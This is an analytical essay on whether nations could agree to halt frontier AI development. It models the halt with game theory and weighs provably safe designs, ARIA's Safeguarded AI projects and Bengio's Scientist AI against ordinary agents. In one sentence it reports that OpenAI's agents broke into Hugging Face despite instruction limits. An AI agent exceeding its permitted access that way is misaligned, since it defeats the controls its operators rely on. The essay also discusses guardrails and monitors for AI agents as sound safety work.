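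Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but either will settle for a hare if he thinks the other is about to leave. What each power does depends on how far it trusts the other. If q is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when

0.656q + 0.080(1 − q) > 0.508q + 0.275(1 − q)

which means q has to be above about 57 per cent. (This threshold, like the others below, is arithmetic from the thesis's formulas. The thesis does not print it.)

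In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach the same structure through a different argument and call it a trust dilemma. They argue that a race to superintelligence could provoke a war between nuclear powers, end in a loss of control, or give whoever runs the winning project too much power at home. Informed states would then prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to. They propose to build the missing trust through verification, meaning inspections and other checks that states are keeping their promises.

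They are hopeful about verification because it has tended to work when the restricted technology looks quite unlike its civilian counterpart and isn't integrated into the economy, as would be true of a superintelligence project. A safe design fits these conditions less well, because in ARIA's original plan it starts from a frontier model, and the higher its interim return, the more of the economy runs on it. The earnings that make restraint attractive could therefore also make cheating harder to detect.

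### How long, and for how much?

Restraint can only be an equilibrium if holding back pays better than racing alone. With the thesis's other numbers, that requires

0.989a > 0.475 + 0.049a

or a retained value above about 0.505. With no interim return at all, the safe design meets this condition if it takes up to 13.1 years. A longer programme has to earn something along the way.

These limits apply to a power that is certain its rival will show restraint. Governments are never certain of this, so the last column gives the interim return that a power needs if it puts the chance of its rival's restraint at 80 per cent.

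| Duration | Interim return needed if certain of the rival | Needed if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | None | None |
| 13 years | None | 10% |
| 15 years | 9% | 18% |
| 20 years | 23% | 32% |
| 30 years | 37% | 44% |

Dalrymple's conditions for a cooperative equilibrium were a duration of less than 15 years and an interim return of more than 5 per cent. His formulas are slightly stricter, since a 5 per cent return supports restraint for only 14.2 years and 15 years requires 8.6 per cent. Restraint for the 20 years in *A Narrow Path* would require a safe design that earned nearly a quarter of what unrestricted AI would, starting in the first year.

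In the thesis, Dalrymple also estimated that opinion in 2024 stood at 30 years of research and an interim return of 3 per cent. With those beliefs, each power would get 0.23 from mutual restraint and 0.28 from mutual racing, so neither would want an agreement even if the other were sure to keep it. He called this region "deadlock". With no interim return, deadlock starts at about 25 years of research.

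ARIA's demonstration was meant to move opinion to 13 years and 6 per cent. Restraint is only just an equilibrium at those values. Each power would need to be about 87 per cent sure that the other would also show restraint, compared with 57 per cent in the ten-year case. Persuading governments that the safe route is feasible would therefore have left most of the diplomacy undone. ARIA's 2026 thesis no longer includes the model.

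These durations depend heavily on the discount rate. Restraint with no interim return could last 69 years at a rate of 1 per cent a year, but only seven at 10 per cent. A central bank's interest rate reflects how investors value money over time, but a president who faces an election in two years may be much less patient.

### How dangerous must ordinary AI look?

The model's result depends mostly on the assumed 50 per cent accident risk. In the ten-year case, a power that puts the risk below about 34 per cent will race even against a rival it trusts completely. Suppose one power thinks the risk is 50 per cent and the other thinks it is 20 per cent. The second expects a payoff of 0.79 from racing alone and 0.66 from restraint, so it will race. If the first power knows this, it will race too.

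The lower the estimated risk, the less time powers would be willing to wait for a safe design. At a risk of 15 per cent, powers that trusted each other would accept just under three years without an interim return, and at 5 per cent about nine months. Dalrymple's July 2026 estimate of under 5 per cent for an AI catastrophe isn't quite the same quantity, since it includes the effect of whatever precautions people end up taking, but a government that agreed with him would have little reason to wait a decade.

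Patience can make up for some of this. In the thesis's chart for a discount rate of 1 per cent, a ten-year programme with an interim return of 16.6 per cent needs an accident risk of only about 9 per cent. On the same chart, restraint becomes the better choice regardless of what the rival does only when the accident risk reaches about 90 per cent.

### What the scale hides

The model treats losing the race as nine-tenths as bad as a catastrophic accident, because a loser keeps 0.1 of the winner's value and the accident's victims keep nothing. Some governments may see it that way, but people who worry about extinction do not. If a loser kept half of the winner's value, the confidence needed in the ten-year case would fall from 57 to 41 per cent. The limits on duration would not change, because they apply when the rival holds back, and nobody then risks losing to ordinary AI.

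The scale also gives a year without AI's returns the same score as a year after an accident, which is 0. That is wrong if the accident is human extinction, because people waiting for better AI are still alive. If a year of waiting is worth a quarter as much as a year with ordinary AI that works, the effect in the formula is the same as an interim return of 25 per cent, and powers that trusted each other could hold back for about 21 years instead of 13. Scoring both as 0 seems to be the most serious flaw in the model, and correcting it favours restraint.

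The model also makes restraint look too attractive by assuming that the loser to a safe design keeps 99 per cent of the winner's value, because Dalrymple expected such a design to serve many countries. Restraint becomes less attractive as that share falls, and in the ten-year case it stops being an equilibrium below about 49 per cent. A treaty would therefore have to settle who gets the benefits before anyone knew which country would win. Bengio's sketch of a treaty includes a promise to share them, but that promise would be hard to enforce against a country that had just won.

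### A model in which catastrophe costs more

In their preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) correct the first of these faults. Their model also has two states that choose once, but the choice is between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. The harm from a catastrophe, C, is measured against the benefit of a safe win and can be many times larger.

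Their formulas give thresholds for two equally strong states that expect the winner to take everything and have little doubt that superintelligence is possible. If C is below about 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, as in Dalrymple's main case. Above 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races. A government that considers extinction ten times as bad as victory is good would therefore pause on its own, at a risk far below the 34 per cent that Dalrymple's model requires.

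If one state is stronger than the other, an agreement can fail in a way that Dalrymple's symmetrical model can't show. Suppose C is 2, and the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice. The leader does best by pausing, whatever its rival does. But the weaker state can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing while the leader pauses, and it finds the risk worth taking. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "subversion".

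Roussel and colleagues let catastrophe be as bad as governments think it is, but their pause has no length, and a state that waits loses only its place in the race. Dalrymple includes the other losses from delay but understates how bad catastrophe would be. Neither model can show how long a halt would last between unequal powers that fear extinction.

Both models also assume that the two sides agree about the risk and make one permanent choice, which Roussel and colleagues acknowledge are simplifications. They expect that further players would make restraint harder. If a power had to trust five rivals instead of one, and their choices were independent, it would need about 89 per cent confidence in each to be 57 per cent sure of them all. They also point out that a state is not a single player, because a governing party may care more about the next election than about the country's interests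 over 15 years.

The numbers in both models are guesses, so a treaty shouldn't include a threshold such as 13.1 years. The models are more useful for showing which guesses matter. A negotiator could learn from them that bringing two governments' risk estimates closer together is very valuable, and that a few points of interim return matter much less for a 10-year programme than for a 20-year one.

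### What enforcement changes

An enforced halt doesn't require both powers to prefer restraint, because it is meant to remove the option of racing. This matters most for programmes that take longer than about 13 years. If a programme takes 20 years and earns nothing in the meantime, then under the thesis's other assumptions each power gets 0.35 if both hold back and 0.28 if both race, so both would like an agreement. But a power that races alone gets 0.49. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust doesn't solve it, because each power gains by breaking the agreement even when it is certain that its rival will keep it.

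Inspectors can solve it if they catch enough cheats. Suppose they catch a secret project in time with probability d, and the cheat then ends up as badly off as the loser of a race, with 0.1. Cheating pays less than restraint if

0.1d + 0.49(1 − d) < 0.35

which is true when d is above about 36 per cent. The thesis has no inspectors, so this is an extension of its model, and the punishment is an assumption. The result is still encouraging, because a halt wouldn't need perfect detection to deter a rational government.

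But a government would start its secret project when and where it thought inspectors were weakest, so the lowest value of d over the 20 years matters more than the average. If better algorithms let a small cluster do the work of a large one, d could fall long after everyone had signed. The honest power would also suffer most if cheating went undetected, with its payoff dropping from 0.35 to 0.07.

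In the ten-year case, neither power wants to cheat on a partner it trusts, so inspectors only have to reassure each side that the other is holding back. In the model, both powers would rather race than wait more than 25 years with no interim return, so neither would join a halt. A halt that lasts for "decades", as the MIRI team wants, would therefore need governments that are more patient than investors, or that consider extinction far worse than delay.

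### When the halt ends

Each power needs less confidence in the other to keep waiting as the ten years pass, because less of the sacrifice lies ahead. The required confidence is about 40 per cent after five years, and 28 per cent once the safe design is finished and using it requires no sacrifice.

However, it never reaches zero. Suppose the halt ends with a finished safe design, but ordinary AI is as dangerous as before. A power that keeps to the safe design while its rival races still has only a 5 per cent chance of winning. If each expects the other to rush back to ordinary AI, both will do so, even though they have a safer alternative that is just as valuable.

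A safe design that could beat ordinary AI 24 per cent of the time would change that. A power would then do best to keep using it whatever its rival did, and mutual racing would no longer be an equilibrium. The design wouldn't need even odds, because the safe side gains so much more from a win than it would by racing. An exit condition should therefore cover both proof of safety and how the safe design performs against the ordinary AI that someone could build once the rules lapse.

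Dalrymple's answer to a rush to resume development when the halt ended was that safe systems should by then provide a defence against rogue AI. If that defence worked, a rush would do little harm, but if it was late, the halt would have to continue and governments might not wait. Roussel and colleagues expect a state to pause only until it would gain more by getting ahead of its rival than by making its AI even safer. A government that expected others to rush on the last day would have a reason to start in secret a few months earlier.

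## Could it compete with ordinary AI in use?

In Dalrymple's game model, the safe design's earnings during the wait are a single number. In practice, they would depend on whether customers bought the design, which ARIA meant to find out. When Dalrymple planned Safeguarded AI, he listed three reasons people gave for expecting provably safe systems to fail, and planned a demonstration to answer each.

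| What doubters said | Planned demonstration | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | A tool that lets experts who aren't mathematicians write models and specifications | Work continues |
| Training an AI that provably meets a specification wouldn't be economically competitive | A learned controller, in simulation, with proven limits on risk and better performance than controllers without them | ARIA cancelled the machine-learning work in November 2025 |
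| Nobody would use such an AI, because the economy would adopt ordinary AI | An organisation that keeps one running in production | ARIA dropped the second phase of applications in 2026 |

Both doubts about competition therefore remain unresolved. Dalrymple had hoped a successful programme would reveal a safe design that took ten years and yielded 20 per cent of unrestricted AI's value in the meantime. No project got far enough to measure what share of that value a safe design could yield.

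### What ARIA's projects achieved

The pilot projects could not have shown whether provably safe AI could compete with ordinary AI in use. In his August 2024 call for proposals, Dalrymple offered £5.4m to about ten teams, which would spend 12 to 15 months interviewing customers, collecting data and writing models by hand. Two to four teams would then share a little over £8m to build products with the programme's AI tools. His stretch goal was for one operator to be using a product by 2028.

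He also required teams to work in favourable fields, where the science was settled, small errors did not ruin predictions, and a lack of trust already kept AI out. These rules were sensible for a first demonstration, but success in such a field would have been little evidence that the approach could work for AI that writes reports or runs a sales department.

The electricity project shows why buyers might want a safety guarantee. Britain will soon have millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries, and small changes in when they draw power could free up as much energy as several big power plants. A control centre can't direct them all, but AI could let each device set its own timing. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) says grid operators haven't adopted this method because it lacks safety guarantees.

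The project's website, PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, lists two outputs for 2026. One is a study of how AI data centres could help stabilise the grid by limiting the power their chips draw. The other, *GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026), presents a training method for large numbers of household devices. Each device has its own neural network, which acts on local readings without communicating with the others. Before deployment, the networks are trained on a model of the power lines. The training is "primal–dual", which means it penalises the networks for exceeding the lines' limits and raises the penalty while the breaches continue. This makes the devices more likely to stay within those limits but does not prove that they always will.

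The website also cites an International Energy Agency estimate that smart flexibility could save $270bn in grid upgrades worldwide by 2040, or about $18bn a year over 15 years. That estimate covers the value of flexible devices regardless of how they are controlled. The guarantee adds only the part of those savings that operators would refuse to pursue without it.

Other teams were further from having a controller. ARIA reports that the team led by HASH has identified and validated the most promising uses of Safeguarded AI in pharmaceutical supply chains and is working with industrial partners. Lower costs and more punctual deliveries are still aims. Lindus Health (2025), which runs clinical trials, announced a project on safer AI for trial design with Nobuko Yoshida's group at Oxford. Yoshida and Dave Parker also lead a project on AI for business processes. It uses PRISM, a program that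 can calculate, for example, how likely a modelled process is to miss a deadline.

By late 2026, none of these projects was known to have published a comparison between a controller with a proven risk limit and one without, so nobody knows how much the limit would reduce performance. It is also unclear who would pay to update a world model after the grid or the supply chain changed.

ARIA's newer projects address an easier question. In 2024 Dalrymple left verified software out of his call because AI researchers already considered it possible and valuable. By late 2026, ARIA was backing eight security projects with £22m, about four times the budget for the pilots. These projects could show that AI makes proofs cheap enough for widely used software, but they won't show whether a grid operator would trust a proven AI to run a grid.

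### What a guarantee costs

The cost is easiest to see in image classifiers, where researchers have measured it for years. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, and good ordinary networks label more than 95 per cent of them correctly. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2024), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, trained networks for which a verifier could prove that small changes to a photograph would not change its label. Their results were among the best of their kind:

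| Largest change allowed to each colour value | Correct on unaltered photographs | Correct, with a proof |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 80% | 63% |
| 3.1% | 53% | 35% |

Even the weaker guarantee lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs by about 15 points, and the stronger one lowers it by more than 40. The network has to be easy to analyse as well as accurate, so it learns fewer of the fine distinctions that help with real pictures.

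Another method keeps more of the accuracy by using more computation. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues made thousands of noisy copies of each picture, used a network to remove most of the noise, and counted how often an existing classifier gave each label. They certified the correct label for 71 per cent of the pictures on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. Each certificate is very likely, but not certain, to be right, and it covers only tiny changes, at most about an eighth of one per cent of each colour value if spread evenly over the picture.

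A gatekeeper might avoid both drawbacks, since its proof may cover only the gate and the backup, as in the water tank example. Its drawbacks are instead that the gate blocks some good actions and that people have to write and audit the world model.

Verified software has a much better commercial record. Amazon's cloud service runs a program a billion times a second to decide whether each request may go ahead. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, 2024) describes how engineers spent four years rebuilding it with proofs in Dafny. The new version ran three times as fast, partly because the proofs let engineers rewrite slow parts and still know that the program gave the same answers.

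Verified software isn't always faster than ordinary software. CompCert is a verified compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a processor. Xavier Leroy reported in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009) that the programs it compiled ran 7 to 12 per cent slower on average than those compiled by GCC, a standard compiler, at GCC's ordinary optimisation settings. A company sells CompCert anyway, and one customer has used it for the software that controls emergency generators at nuclear power plants, where a compiler error matters far more than a slightly slower program.

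Demand for verified software may grow as AI gets better at finding bugs. ARIA (2026) argues that removing whole classes of software weakness would let defenders focus on the rest and make successful attacks more expensive. But Amazon's engineers could define success as giving the same answers as the old program, and CompCert's specification is the meaning of a programming language. Customers could swap in the verified product without changing much else. An AI that manages a hospital has no old program to match, so writing its specification would be a large part of the cost.

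### The tool and the agent

The debate over whether non-agentic AI could compete began long before ChatGPT. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the institute that later became MIRI for neglecting what he called tool AI. His example was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. He thought a far more intelligent system could work the same way, calculating the best action, explaining it along with the alternatives, and leaving the decision to a person.

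Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that Google Maps is an easy case because everybody agrees on what makes a route good. A plan to shorten hospital waiting lists might have thousands of consequences, too many for anyone to read. The tool would have to select which ones to show, and selecting well would require a model of what people care about. So Yudkowsky thought that building tools would still require much of the work on human values that Karnofsky hoped to avoid.

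In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents would earn more than tools because they don't wait for a person to carry out their advice. He also expected agents to become more intelligent, because they can choose which data to study, which experiment to run and how long to think about a problem, and can learn to make those choices better. A pure tool leaves those choices to people or fixed rules.

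Waiting for human approval slows some work much more than other work. If a laboratory experiment takes a week and a scientist needs an hour to approve it, approval adds 0.6 per cent to the time. If an AI is fixing a program that takes ten seconds to run, and a programmer needs a minute to read each change, every attempt takes seven times as long. As the AI improves, the programmer finds errors less often, and the minute of review becomes harder to justify.

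Eric Drexler gave the most developed answer in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He expected advanced AI to consist of many services, each with a limited task and limited time and computation. One service might design a bridge while others checked its strength and estimated the cost. He argued that together they could do whatever a general agent could, including developing new services, without any single system needing long-term goals of its own.

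Drexler's services can act, so many of them would be agents under the definition used here. He and Branwen could both be right if customers want AI that acts but only ever give it limited jobs. In that case, a system that only predicts would struggle to compete, but AI that acts within a proven limit could still compete.

### What customers want in 2026

Branwen's economic prediction has held up well. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, became generally available in May 2025. When Anthropic announced a funding round in February 2026, it said the product was earning more than $2.5bn a year, over twice the rate at the start of January. The figure is Anthropic's own and covers one product, and programming suits agents unusually well because a computer can check much of the result. Still, customers who could have used a chatbot for advice about their code paid for an agent that changed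 the code itself.

Yoshua Bengio acknowledged to Wiblin that agents with goals are "what the world is demanding and building". Goldman reports that at Davos in 2025 he said companies were investing in agents because that was where they could make "the fast buck", and that he called the pressure to automate work "irresistible". Even ARIA now designs its proof tools assuming that AI agents will use them more than people will.

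There is less evidence for Branwen's claim about intelligence, but it points the same way. In April 2025 OpenAI published scores for its o3 model on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. o3 answered about 20 per cent correctly on its own and about 25 per cent when it could search the web and run code. Newer models do far better, but the comparison is still useful because the model was the same both times. Deciding what to look up made it better even at answering questions, the only task a non-agentic system is meant to do.

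A non-agentic system could recover some of that gain if ordinary code did the searching. Scientist AI's scaffold could run a fixed set of searches and give the results to the Predictor. But the programmers would have to decide in advance how to search, while an agent can change its plan after reading the first page.

Drexler's forecast is harder to judge. As he expected, users mostly give agents limited jobs, such as rebuilding a piece of software. But he pictured many specialised services, and one general model does most of these jobs. Only instructions and outside controls limit what it does, and such limits can be weak, as OpenAI found when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

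### Would Scientist AI cost more?

Bengio responds to the commercial objection that buyers would give up very little. In Wiblin's summary, Scientist AI need not cost more than ordinary AI, engineers could build it step by step, and it might be more capable as well as more honest. If that were true, Branwen's argument would be much weaker, especially if the agent Bengio plans to build on the Predictor works.

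Wiblin was sceptical because he would expect the companies to be putting money and people into the method if it really produced more capable AI. Bengio replied that they didn't really understand what he was doing, since he hadn't yet published the mathematics. He published it in July, so that explanation is weaker now, although three months is not long for a company to change direction.

Wiblin explained why a leading company might not pursue Scientist AI even if it were a good idea. If the company moved 20 per cent of its staff to Scientist AI and the method failed, it would fall behind its main competitor. A company that was already behind would risk less, and could take the lead if the method worked. Bengio found this plausible, but neither of them could name such a company.

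The claim about training costs has some support. Because Scientist AI would reuse so much of today's training methods, a training run might cost about as much as an ordinary one, plus the cost of the labelling and the Explainer. The claim about capability rests on the argument that learning to tell facts from claims may lead a model to repeat fewer popular mistakes, which a scientist would value. Bengio's theorem is about safety, not how useful the Predictor would be. Until LawZero publishes its comparison of two models trained on the same texts, nobody can say whether honesty reduces capability or increases it.

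The system could be more expensive to run than its training cost suggests. The guardrail needs at least two estimates of harm for every action an agent proposes. If each estimate cost as much as producing the action, two estimates would triple the total cost. With a smaller Predictor that cost a tenth as much to run, they would add 20 per cent, but it would probably miss more dangers.

Companies already pay for monitors that watch their agents, and Bengio wants to improve on those first. This is probably his best way into the market, because a company could replace its monitor without giving up its agent, and it would notice quickly if the new monitor missed fewer attacks or raised fewer false alarms.

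### Safety-critical control

Guaranteed safe AI has its best chance of competing on merit in power grids, aircraft and medical devices. Operators there already have to show that their systems are safe, and a proof can save them other work. Since 2011, an aviation standard called DO-333 has let makers of aircraft software replace some of their tests with formal analysis. An ordinary agent that performed slightly better but lacked such evidence would be hard to certify.

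Existing safety rules would cover much of what is needed here, so whatever regime follows a halt would have to add few new ones. But a proven AI controller would also have to beat controllers that contain no AI. An ordinary AI agent could help engineers design a conventional controller, which the engineers could then verify, and the agent would never be connected to the grid. Where such a controller is nearly as good, the grid operator has little reason to pay for a world model and the people to audit it. The proven AI would have the advantage where conventional methods can't cope, as may happen when a controller must coordinate millions of electric cars and heat pumps.

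Scientist AI would be less useful as a controller, since its harm estimates come without proof. It could still warn a plant's operators that a planned step looked dangerous.

### Research and forecasting

Systems that only predict already succeed in science. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run an AI model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025, and the Centre says the AI model is up to 20 per cent better on some measures. This happened without a ban on AI agents for weather. Customers wanted a forecast and could check the next day whether it was right.

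Scientist AI could win on merit if its probabilities turned out to be more accurate than an ordinary model's. Buyers could check this on forecasts that resolve soon, such as next month's prices or the result of a drug trial that reports in the spring. But they can't wait to see whether a new AI causes a catastrophe, so they would have to trust the training method on questions like that. An ordinary model might have an equally good record on everyday questions and still mislead people about the risk of catastrophe, so customers choosing by track record would have no reason to prefer the honest system.

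A scientist has time to approve each experiment in a laboratory, but not in mathematics or computer science, where an AI can test an idea in seconds and go straight on to the next. In those fields, a pure predictor would probably lose to agents unless the law kept agents out. These fields include AI research, where Bengio most wants to replace agents.

Guaranteed safe AI has a smaller role here. A mathematician can use an ordinary agent and run its proof through a proof checker, which already provides the guarantee that matters. In biology, no proof can show that a theory is true.

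### Office and software work

Both designs would find it hardest to compete in general office work. A manager who asks an agent to organise a conference wants it to book the rooms, follow up with the speakers and deal with the caterer. A Predictor could estimate which caterer was most likely to turn up, but somebody would still have to make the phone calls. A gatekeeper could enforce a spending limit, but it couldn't prove that the agent would treat the speakers decently, because no one has a specification of a well-run conference.

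Software is a partial exception. When a program has a short specification, customers may well prefer one that comes with a proof, as Amazon did. But an ordinary agent can write both the program and the proof, so the market for verified code could grow very large without taking customers away from ordinary agents.

A halt would not remove existing agents from this market. Under MIRI's draft treaty, people could keep using the models they already had, so offices would spend the halt getting used to the agents of 2026. A safe design would have to be better than those agents to attract customers, and it would face stronger ones when the halt ended. Without a legal restriction, a pure predictor or an AI that could act only with a proof would probably lose most of this work. Bengio's planned agent might compete on merit, but nobody can judge that before it exists.

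### What the law would have to do

Making companies pay for the harm their agents cause would help safe AI compete in some cases. Suppose an ordinary agent saves a firm £100 on each job and does serious damage once in 10,000 jobs, while a safe agent saves £80 and does the same damage once in 100,000.

| Damage in a serious accident | Ordinary agent's gain after damages | Safe agent's gain after damages |
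|---|---|---|
| £100,000 | £90 | £79 |
| £300,000 | £70 | £77 |

A firm that has to pay for damage its AI causes will choose the safe agent once accidents are expensive enough, but if other people bear the damage, it will choose the ordinary agent however expensive accidents are. Liability can't deal with the disasters a halt is meant to prevent, because no firm could pay for them and perhaps nobody would be left to sue. To prevent those, a government would have to forbid the most capable ordinary agents or set conditions on their use.

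A law less drastic than a ban might let companies run powerful agents only behind an approved guardrail. This would create a market for Scientist AI, and customers would still have agents that carry out tasks. Regulators would then need a way to tell an effective guardrail from a cheap one that approves nearly everything, and tests on known attacks would only partly help.

For guaranteed safe AI, the law could require a certificate for particular actions, such as disconnecting a substation, and a regulator could check that easily. Requiring a certificate for everything an agent did would in effect ban agents from offices, because nobody could write the specifications.

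The restriction would also have to apply across all the major economies. A country that allowed ordinary agents could export the software, designs and legal advice they produced, and customs officers could not tell whether an agent had written a contract. Companies elsewhere would lose business to cheaper rivals and press their governments to relax the rules. The coalition enforcing the halt would therefore have to keep inspecting data centres after the halt ended, to check which AI people were running as well as which they were training.
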